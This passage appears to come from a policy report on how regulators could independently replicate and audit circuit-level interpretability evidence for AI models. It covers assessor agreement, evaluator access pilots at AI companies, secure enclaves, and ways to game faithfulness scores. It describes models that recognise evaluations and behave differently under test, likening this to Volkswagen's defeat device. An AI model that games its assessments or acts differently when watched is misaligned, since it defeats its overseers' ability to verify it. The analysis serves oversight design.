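Every specification in Mahale's study ran on the same software. A bug in that software could have made thousands of specifications agree on a wrong answer, and a developer who repeats an analysis in-house runs the same risk. To catch such errors, the regulator needs somebody outside the company to repeat the work. The rule must specify what the outsider repeats, how closely the results must match, and how much of the model the outsider can see.

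### Four ways to repeat an analysis

Replication can mean anything from running the developer's script again to starting over with nothing but the weights.

| Repeat | What the assessor does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the developer's code on the same weights and data | Misreported scores, missing files, the wrong model version | Bugs in the code |
| Rediscovery | Searches the weights for a circuit without seeing the developer's answer | A circuit that the developer found by luck or picked from many searches | A bias in the search method, if both use it |
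| Fresh test | Freezes the developer's circuit and scores it on new prompts and behaviours | A circuit that fits only the developer's examples | Bugs in the scoring code |
| Different tools | Writes new code, or uses another method such as a probe | Bugs and biases in the developer's tools | Flaws in prompts that both parties use |

Suppose the developer's code should ablate everything outside a refusal circuit but mistakenly leaves the last ten layers intact. Those layers do much of the refusing by themselves, so the circuit scores 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.60. Rerunning the code gives 0.95 again, and testing on new prompts gives about the same score because the code still leaves those layers intact. An assessor who searches for the circuit with the same code may find different connections, which will also score well. The assessor gets 0.60 only by writing new code. But running new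 code on the developer's prompts won't reveal that a circuit fits only those prompts, so a high-stakes filing needs several kinds of replication.

The rerun takes the least work and should come first, since further checks have little point if the developer's own code doesn't reproduce the reported number. The pilot protocol described earlier relies mainly on this step.

Rediscovery is the hardest to interpret, because finding a second sufficient circuit refutes the developer's claim only if the developer claimed to have found the only mechanism. Otherwise, the assessor should score both circuits by the same procedure and check whether the developer's circuit still passes.

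### Two published explanations of one behaviour

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same behaviour in contradictory ways. Both examined small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a list into one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the networks sort the rearrangements into families and use those to work out the answer. A third study later showed that each explanation was partly right, and that nobody could compare them directly because the two teams had used different methods.

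Rerunning the code would probably not have helped, because each paper's code could reproduce that paper's results. A regulator would have had two successful replications and two incompatible explanations. Resolving the conflict required a common framework, so when two analyses disagree, the regulator should have each team apply its own tests to the other's explanation before anyone rules on the filing.

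Lan and colleagues want the field to build a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism that don't fit into papers, and to develop auditing guidelines from that material. They also propose tracking the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. This would be the most useful idea for a regulator, who could look up every accepted filing that depends on an ablation method if researchers discover the method is unreliable. The platform would help less with proprietary models, since outsiders can't run the experiments. Lan and colleagues haven't tested such a system, and they warn that a study can pass a checklist and gain a false appearance of rigour.

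### What counts as agreement

A rule that passes a filing whenever two assessors each find a score inside the window can miss a large disagreement between them. With a window of 0.9 to 1.1, one assessor could report 0.91 and the other 1.09. Both scores pass, but the circuit falls short of the model in the first result and overshoots it in the second, so at least one assessor has probably made a mistake or measured something else.

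Testing laboratories have a standard way to decide whether two results are too far apart. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates two sources of variation. Repeatability is the variation when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and its standard deviation is s_r. Laboratories also differ from one another, with a standard deviation of s_L. The two combine into the reproducibility standard deviation:

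s_R = √(s_L² + s_r²)

The reproducibility limit is then

R = 1.96 × √2 × s_R ≈ 2.8 × s_R

Two laboratories that apply the same method correctly to identical material should get results within R of each other about 95% of the time. The formula for R includes √2 because both results vary. For example, if s_r were 0.01 and s_L were 0.02, s_R would be about 0.022 and R about 0.06.

| Assessor A | Assessor B | Both between 0.9 and 1.1 | Within 0.06 of each other |
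|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1.09 | Yes | No |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.89 | 0.91 | No | Yes |

In the last row, both assessors found a score of about 0.90, so they agree even though one passes the circuit and the other fails it. The filing fails because the average is too close to the edge of the window for its confidence interval to fit inside. The regulator should therefore check agreement first and then apply the cutoff to the combined result.

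The limit, R, is useful only if it is small. If s_R between assessors is 0.1, R is 0.28, which is wider than the whole window, so almost any two passing results would "agree". A regulator could refuse to use any measurement whose R exceeds, say, a third of the window. It would have to estimate R beforehand by giving the same models to many teams. Studies under ISO 5725 commonly use eight to fifteen laboratories. The limit applies only when everyone follows the same method, so an assessor who uses different tools needs a separate criterion, such as whether a probe and an ablation identify the same layers.

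### Assessors who make the same mistake

A second assessor adds less protection if both tend to go wrong on the same filings. When each wrongly accepts a bad explanation with probability p, the chance that both do is

P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table uses p = 10%.

| Correlation | Both wrongly accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
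| 1 | 10% |

If two assessors each wrongly accept 10% of inadequate filings and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to accept a filing cuts the false acceptance rate by less than half, because when one wrongly accepts a filing, the other does too 55% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would fall by nine-tenths. Shared software, shared training, or a habit of reading the developer's conclusion before starting could easily cause this correlation.

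The regulator can estimate the correlation between the assessors' errors by testing them on models that contain a planted mechanism. Suppose both assessors judge the same 200 wrong explanations of such models. Each accepts 20, including 11 that the other also accepts. Both therefore accept 5.5% of the explanations, which gives a correlation of 0.5. A regulator that found this would do better to require separate code than to add a third assessor who uses the same library.

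Extra assessors also make it harder for a correct explanation to pass. If each wrongly rejects 10% of good filings and their errors are independent, a filing that needs both approvals fails 19% of the time. Calling in a third assessor to break ties would lower the failure rate to 2.8% but raise false acceptance from 1% to 2.8%. Finding out why the first two disagreed takes longer, but it may expose a fault that a vote would leave in place.

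No regulator has written such a rule for circuits, but one might work as follows. At Level 2 of the ladder proposed earlier, one assessor reruns the code and carries out a new test. At Level 3, the assessor also searches for the circuit independently. At Level 4, two teams work from the weights with separately written code, and neither sees the other's results until both have submitted theirs. The regulator picks the teams at random from an approved list and pays them from fees charged to all developers, so a team gains nothing by pleasing a particular company. Developers may object to a team that works for a competitor, but they can't choose the replacement. The regulator counts every replication that anyone starts, including those that fail.

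### Fourteen calculations of the same accident

Nuclear engineers have tested how well expert teams agree when they analyse the same accident. The BEMUSE programme, which the OECD ran from 2004 to 2010, compared methods for estimating the uncertainty in simulations of a large pipe break. Fourteen teams from ten countries took part, using six families of simulation software. Most of them estimated the uncertainty with Wilks' formula. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) reports the outcome.

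The teams began with an accident that engineers had staged in an experimental reactor, so they could compare their results with measurements. Ten teams submitted uncertainty ranges. For the second of two temperature peaks, the ranges were between 127 and 599 K wide, and the upper limits differed by up to 200 K. A regulator compares the upper limit with the legal maximum. One team's upper limit was below the temperature the instruments had recorded.

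The next exercise concerned a pipe break at the Zion nuclear power plant in Illinois. This time the organisers gave every team common plant data and a list of uncertain inputs with recommended ranges. The teams' best estimates of the peak temperature still differed by up to 141 K, and all 14 uncertainty ranges overlapped by only 17 K, from 1,221 to 1,238 K. This was partly because three teams used only the common inputs and ignored uncertainty in the simulation's physics.

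Glaeser and colleagues attribute much of the spread to a "user effect", meaning that results depend on who runs the software. Some teams had used their own judgement to set ranges for important inputs and made them too narrow. Glaeser and colleagues still consider the methods mature enough for licensing, and argue that it is acceptable for people with different experience to reach different results. All four worked at participating organisations, so they were partly judging their own methods. A difference of 200 K could decide a licence, since one team might put the upper limit at 1,050 °C and another at 1,250 °C, on either side of the 1,200 °C maximum. They recommend 150 to 200 simulation runs instead of 59 when a result comes close to the maximum, but more runs would not correct a badly chosen input.

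A regulator should hold an exercise like BEMUSE for circuits before it sets a reproducibility limit. Teams could analyse the same small models with planted circuits, and the organisers could check their answers against those circuits, as BEMUSE checked its teams' answers against an experimental reactor. BEMUSE took almost seven years, by which time any commercial language model would be obsolete, but circuit analysis needs no reactor, and the organisers could repeat the exercise with new models each year.

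### The two-trial standard for drugs

The FDA has the best-known replication rule. A 1962 law required drug companies to prove effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and because "investigations" is plural, the FDA generally asked for at least two trials. If a drug does nothing, a trial has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a significant benefit. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025² = 0.0625%, or one in 1,600.

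One larger trial can reach the same level of statistical significance as two smaller ones, but if a hospital records outcomes badly or the trial enrols unusual patients, more data from the same trial will reproduce the error. Two trials with the same design can also share a flaw, which is the same problem as with correlated assessors.

The standard has weakened. In 1997 Congress allowed FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and approvals on a single trial became common. In February 2026 FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this would be the default. They argued that scientists now understand diseases and drugs well enough to have grounds for confidence other than a second trial.

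That argument applies poorly to circuits. Confirmatory evidence for a drug can come from well-established biology or from its effect on a related disease, but interpretability has little comparable background knowledge. A second drug trial can also take years and exposes more patients to a treatment that may not work, whereas a second circuit analysis mainly requires computing power, skilled staff and access to the model. Access is the hardest of these for most outsiders to get.

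### What outside evaluators can see now

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto a report.

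The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions against it.

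Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the report. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

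METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This would have counted as a successful replication on a form that recorded only the overall risk rating.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

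| Group | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions), training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records |
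| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors already included time to fix problems before publication. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

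The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive. During the six-week pilot, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would have to receive the unredacted version directly, particularly since a developer may want to redact a filing's list of connections.

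Neither company's arrangement is independent replication of a circuit. Employee-like access at Anthropic could in principle include weights and internal activity, but METR's first assessment was about the pace of research. At OpenAI, only Goodfire has been publicly assigned to analyse internals, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Under the rule above, a regulator would probably want another team to check Goodfire's results.

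Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, is another critic of the pilots. She told NPR that the groups have very narrow access and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly enough to prevent a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

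Even with full access to a model, an evaluator would need a safety claim as precise as the one in the biological weapons filing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

### Testing weights without copying them

Developers guard their weights closely, since anyone who copies them has the model. A secure enclave, the trusted execution environment in the pilot protocol, allows an assessor to run tests on weights that the assessor can't copy. It works roughly like this:

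1. The developer and the assessor agree on the test code and record its cryptographic fingerprint.
2. A chip loads the code into protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and signs a report containing the fingerprint.
3. The developer's system checks the report and then releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the enclave.
4. The code runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on, such as scores.

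The assessor can also load encrypted prompts, so the developer doesn't learn them in advance. The signed report proves which code ran. To prove that it ran on the right model, the code must also fingerprint the weights, and the assessor must compare that fingerprint with the one for the model in public use. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted signing keys, so it would be safer for a third party to host the machine than the developer.

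Enclaves suit reruns and fresh tests, where the assessor knows beforehand what code to run. Rediscovery is harder to do in an enclave, because the analyst looks at intermediate results to decide what to try next, and each result reveals a little about the weights. That work might need staff on the developer's premises.

Model size is the other limit, and a rough calculation shows why Seth and Sankarapu call full patching above 405 billion parameters an aspiration. The table gives the computation needed to ablate every attention head, one at a time, on 1,000 prompts of 100 word fragments each. It uses the dimensions of Meta's open Llama models and assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 GB of memory, performs 400 trillion operations a second.

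| Parameters | Memory for weights | H100s needed to hold them | Attention heads | Computing time on one H100 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 1,024 | 1 hour |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 5,120 | 2 days |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 16,128 | 38 days |

The pilot's example budget of one day on one H100 covers only the smallest model. Newer chips have more memory, and spreading the work over many chips would make 38 days manageable. Connections are a much bigger problem, because the largest model has about 129 million possible connections between heads in different layers, and ablating each one separately would take one chip more than 800 years. Most searches instead use fast approximations, which are noisier.

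Checking a known circuit takes far less computation than an exhaustive search. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a sufficiency score needs only a few runs per prompt, or some minutes of chip time once the model is loaded. Ablating each connection in a 1,000-connection circuit would take a little over two days. An assessor could therefore run a fresh test on a very large model inside an enclave, provided the enclave can span enough chips, long before an exhaustive search there becomes feasible.

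## Keeping the test meaningful when developers aim at it

A pass mark gives developers a reason to raise their scores, and the scores may then stop measuring what the regulator chose them to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the idea in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it in 1997. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

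Goodhart's law applies even when everyone is honest. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will end up with some tall players who play badly. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that separates failures like this, where the measure is imperfect, from cases where someone deliberately games it. A regulator of AI models should expect both kinds of failure.

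A faithfulness score can rise in four ways without anyone understanding the model better:

- The developer tries many specifications and files the best result.
- The developer narrows the claim until the explanation fits.
- The developer changes the model so that its explanation looks tidier.
- The model behaves differently under test.

### Picking the friendliest specification

Suppose a circuit's true score is 0.85, the cutoff is 0.90, and measured scores vary around the true one with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single measurement clears the cutoff 16% of the time. If the developer makes k independent tries and files the best, the chance of passing is

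P(pass) = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᵏ

| Independent tries | Chance that the best one passes | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.94 |

Real specifications share a model and often share prompts, so their scores tend to be correlated. If the correlation between any two tries is 0.5, the best of 20 passes about 65% of the time, still four times the rate for one try. The same arithmetic applies whether the tries are private analyses or repeated submissions.

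It is better to limit developers' search for a good result than to raise the cutoff to compensate for it, because a higher cutoff penalizes developers who don't search. To bring the chance of passing after 20 independent tries back down to 16%, the regulator would have to raise the cutoff to about 0.97. A developer whose explanation has a true score of 0.95, and who measures it only once, would then pass about a third of the time instead of 84%.

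The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measured score as the true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing the highest scores does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality. Some circuit scores probably have extreme errors. Miller and colleagues' single-prompt ratios included a few enormous ones, and a developer who searched for the highest average ratio could easily end up selecting for those prompts.

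A developer can also make a test easier to pass by choosing a more flexible method. One way to test an explanation is to learn a mapping from the model's internal activity to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then check whether changing a step has the predicted effect on the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights scored 100% on this kind of test for the indirect object task, which they had never learned to do. A rule that specifies the test but not the permitted mapping would therefore let a developer pass with almost any explanation.

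### Narrowing the claim

Suppose a refusal circuit scores 0.96 on the 60% of prompts that are short and direct, and 0.46 on the rest. If every prompt counts equally, the overall score is 0.76. The developer can raise the score to 0.96 without changing the circuit by restricting the claim to short, direct prompts.

Published circuits can be just as sensitive to the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 circuit found on indirect object sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. All three scores are far too low to pass, but gaps this large would make most cutoffs unreliable. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit can agree with the full model on a single prompt while computing something quite different.

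Developers are often right to narrow a claim, since it should cover only what the evidence supports. Narrowing becomes gaming when a reader mistakes the narrow claim for a broad one. The regulator can require the filing to state, beside the score, what share of the assessor's own list of prompts the claim covers, for example "0.96 on 60% of prompts".

### Higher scores for the same explanations

The clearest demonstration of gaming involves an older kind of explanation, which highlights the words in a text that most influenced a model's answer. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined two scores for these explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency measures how much of that confidence remains when the model sees only those words.

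Their system judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They changed how it responded to incomplete reviews but not to complete ones. Its predictions and the highlighted words stayed the same, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 92.4 before and after, but the comprehensiveness scores rose sharply.

| How the words were chosen | Original score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
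| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The first three rows are real explanation methods. After manipulation, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, while the best unmanipulated method scored 0.38. A regulator with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all three real methods and accepted the randomly chosen words.

This was possible because a review with words deleted looks unlike an ordinary review. Both scores depend on how the model handles these altered reviews, and it can handle them differently from ordinary ones. A developer can therefore change the scores without changing anything a user would see.

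Hsia and colleagues also tested a metric designed to catch a different trick, in which the chosen words merely encode the model's answer. A separate evaluator model tries to recover the right answer from those words, and a large drop in accuracy is supposed to expose the trick. When ten words were chosen only to signal the predicted answer, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to escape detection. With longer explanations, the trick also worked when the researchers could only approximate the evaluator.

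Aiming at a metric can lead developers to make real progress. Researchers who competed to lower error rates on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, had to make real advances in computer vision. But the explanation scores can rise without any such advance.

### Searches that aim at circuit scores

Ablation has a similar weakness because it can put a model into internal states that ordinary prompts never produce. Nobody appears to have repeated the film review experiment on circuit scores, but later studies show what happens when a search optimizes for those scores.

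In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an AI agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for small circuits that stayed above a faithfulness target. Because the agent might learn to exploit the reward, Khadka ran three checks on its circuits for seven behaviours the agent had not trained on. Ablating each circuit removed almost all of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size scored 0. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components earlier researchers had named.

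These results suggest that aiming at faithfulness doesn't have to produce nonsense, at least when the search can't alter the model. The comparison with published components is the weakest of the three checks because the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, enough to touch many of the model's 156 components whether or not those components matter.

Geng and colleagues found a more modest problem in ordinary searches. They ran four search methods 30 times each on tasks in pretrained language models and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Depending on the method, KL divergence with resample ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The difference was usually small, since the higher-ranked circuit matched the full model's answers only one or two percentage points less often on average. A developer who files the highest-scoring of 30 circuits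 may therefore unknowingly file a slightly worse one.

### Changing the model to suit the test

Training can change how simple a circuit looks even when developers aren't trying to influence an assessor. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinarily trained model with one trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. To reach 90% faithfulness on the indirect object task, the ordinary model needed a circuit of about 4,000 connections, while the more robust model needed about 1,000. At 95%, the figures were 16,000 and 2,000. At 70%, which is too low for either circuit to count as an explanation, the ordinary model's circuit was smaller.

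With a cutoff of 0.90 and a limit of 2,000 connections, only the second model would pass. It may well be easier to explain, which a regulator might want to encourage. But the regulator can't tell from the score alone whether the mechanism became simpler or just easier for this test to isolate.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes two methods of retraining image models so that standard interpretability tools give different results, while aiming to preserve the models' performance. The first method targeted the pictures that researchers use to interpret single units, and it left the circuits largely intact. The second targeted the circuits and changed them. So if a circuit score survives manipulation aimed at something else, that is only weak evidence that it would survive being targeted itself.

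Seth and Sankarapu see the same risk in their own pilot. They want resistance to gaming to be a leading design criterion in any future standard for such evidence, and they recommend that pilots include adversarial tests.

### Volkswagen's test mode

In the best-known case of a product behaving differently under test, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

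Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the official test because it was always the same. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. EPA wrote in its violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

EPA already had two further checks. Manufacturers had to retest cars after sale, and EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither check found a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found one by measuring emissions on the road, for a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. The researchers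 had also tested a BMW diesel that met its emissions targets, so the standard was technically achievable.

One week after its first violation notice, EPA (2015) told manufacturers it might test any vehicle under conditions found in "normal operation and use", in addition to the standard cycles. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that this would include road tests. The California Air Resources Board said it would look for similar devices in other manufacturers' cars. In 2016 the European Union made testing with portable equipment a requirement for approving new cars.

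US law had prohibited "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's for decades, whether or not the car passed its test. An AI regulator could adopt the same principle and make it an offence to train or configure a model to behave differently for an assessor. The comparison is limited because Volkswagen's engineers had to write the test mode deliberately. AI models increasingly recognise evaluations, so a model may behave differently under test even if its developer never decided that it should.

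### Fixing the analysis in advance

Pre-registration limits a developer's ability to search for a specification that gives a favorable score. Before anyone calculates the official score, the developer files the specifications it will use, including how flexible any learned mapping may be, and commits to reporting every result.

A drug company registers its trial plan before the data exist, but an AI developer already has the model, so it could run the analysis a hundred times in private and register the version that worked. The assessor can remove part of this advantage by writing new prompts after registration. In the earlier example, if the 0.94 came from luck with the prompts, new measurements will average 0.85 again. If it came from a favourable ablation or metric, the score will stay high on new prompts. Mahale's threshold rule, which discarded most circuits under some metrics and hardly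 any under another, shows how much a setting can change the result. The regulator therefore also has to fix the main settings itself or let the assessor add others.

Developers may reasonably complain that a fixed plan stops them from correcting a bug or adopting a better method. The regulator could accept dated amendments that include reasons until the assessor releases the new prompts. After that, the developer could file a revised analysis, but the original result would stay on the record beside it.

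The random draw of behaviours described earlier also makes it harder to shape a model around the test, provided the developer has frozen both the weights and the circuits before the draw. This causes delay, because every retrained version needs a new draw and new analysis. Filing a search method instead of finished circuits would save some of that time. The regulator might also accept a smaller sample after a minor update, as long as the assessor decides what counts as minor.

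### Tests the developer hasn't seen

Withholding the test prompts makes it harder to train a model on them. The objection is that a developer can't prepare for a secret test or contest a result it can't inspect, and that a regulator could use secret tests to favour one company over another.

The regulator doesn't need to keep its rules secret, so most of this objection doesn't apply. It can publish the settings, the cutoff, the kinds of behaviour and some sample prompts, and withhold only the prompts for the next test. A developer that fails would receive the prompts and scores so that it could appeal. The assessor would then retire those prompts and need a steady supply of new ones, which adds to the cost.

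EPA's approach is a milder alternative. EPA kept the standard driving cycles and presented the additional tests as a way to investigate possible defeat devices. An AI regulator could similarly use the published test to decide whether a model passes, and investigate if the undisclosed test gives a result that differs by more than the known measurement error. This is fairer to the developer, but a model with a suspicious result might stay in use during the investigation.

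Carmakers bore some of the burden of the new tests, but it seems small compared with seven years of undetected cheating. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* reports EPA's warning that certification might take longer, and Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* notes that test cars would probably come back with more miles on them.

Secrecy also protects less if developers can guess the test. Hsia and colleagues succeeded against an evaluator they did not have access to. They could approximate it because its training method and data were available. If an assessor generates all its hidden prompts from one published template, a developer can generate thousands more like them. Several people should write the prompts independently, and in different styles.

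### Evidence that fails in different ways

A developer who can inflate one score may find it much harder to inflate several, but only if the scores have different weaknesses. Geng and colleagues compared KL divergence with two other formulas on automatically found circuits in pretrained models. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%, all three formulas gave a better score to the circuit that matched the model's answers less well. KL divergence used by itself made this error in roughly 29%, so requiring agreement does help. But all three formulas used the same ablated runs, so any distortion from the ablation affected all of them.

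*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates five qualities of an explanation: whether it identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it is stable, whether those components actually cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand it. A regulator could ask for a score on each. But ablation is one of the suggested methods for assessing both the first and the fourth, so the five scores may not be independent evidence.

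*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows what a different kind of test can add. The researchers studied how the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers. A plausible explanation is that the model represents the carried 1 in a particular part of its internal activity. Using a learned mapping, they found such a part, and changing it altered the tens digit as the explanation predicted. But when they removed that part, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1%.

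The part could steer the answer, but the model barely needed it for addition. The mapping had combined two directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that shifts the answer by ten. An assessor who ran only the first test would have accepted the explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the second test isn't conclusive either, because models can compensate for missing parts.

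Extra tests, like extra assessors, make it harder for a correct explanation to pass. An explanation with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests has a 73% chance of passing all three. A regulator can fail fewer correct explanations by using larger samples and by reserving the full set of tests for high-stakes decisions.

### Comparing the test with ordinary use

Just as on-road measurements exposed Volkswagen, the assessor can test an AI model in use by repeating the ablations on a sample of real conversations and comparing the results with those from the test prompts. If ablating circuit C cuts the refusal rate by 90 percentage points on test prompts but by only 50 on similar requests from users, the circuit explains much less of the model's behaviour in use than the filing implies.

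It also helps to know how easily a model could recognise the test. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a simple classifier that distinguished artificial test images from ordinary photographs with 99.19% accuracy for one image model. It explains that visual explanations are open to manipulation when the two kinds of input are this easy to separate. An assessor could train a similar classifier on test prompts and real requests, and rewrite the test prompts if the classifier separates the two well. Low accuracy would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a large model may detect cues that a small classifier misses.

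Developers have good reasons not to hand over real conversations, which contain private information. The secure enclaves described earlier would run the assessor's code on the conversations and release only the scores. Rare requests are a harder problem, because logs may contain almost no real attempts to get help with biological weapons. The assessor would have to rely on related requests, such as questions about anthrax in cattle, which would leave some uncertainty about the dangerous ones.

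### Testing the assessor

The regulator also needs to know whether its assessors would notice a bad explanation. It can mix false filings with real ones, without telling the assessors which are which, and count how many of the false ones they accept.

Convincing false explanations are easy to make. Sutter and colleagues deliberately chose a nonsensical one, that a language model uses singular verbs with masculine subjects and plural verbs with feminine ones, as in "the woman are". The model they tested, Pythia-1b, follows no such rule, but their learned mapping still found a part of its internal activity that appeared to implement it, and the explanation did well on a standard causal test. A person would reject this explanation at once, so it is mainly useful for checking automated assessments. The explanation of the carried 1 would test people better because it sounds right.

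If an assessor rejects all of 20 incorrect filings planted by the regulator, the regulator can be 95% confident that the assessor would accept fewer than 14% of similar filings. Lowering that figure to 5% requires 59 planted filings, all rejected. The regulator should also plant some correct filings, because otherwise an assessor who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Someone has to write each planted filing, and the assessor spends time on it that could have gone to a real one. The results also apply only to the kinds of mistakes the regulator thought to plant. A separate team could keep adding new kinds, including any that assessors have missed before.

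### Penalties

Fines had not stopped manufacturers from using defeat devices before the Volkswagen case. Volkswagen had paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a complaint about them. According to Yacobucci, EPA has repeatedly found such devices since the 1970s, and in 1998 Honda paid $267 million and Ford $7.8 million in fines and pollution mitigation. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Together, the two payments come to about $7,300 per car, not counting its other settlements.

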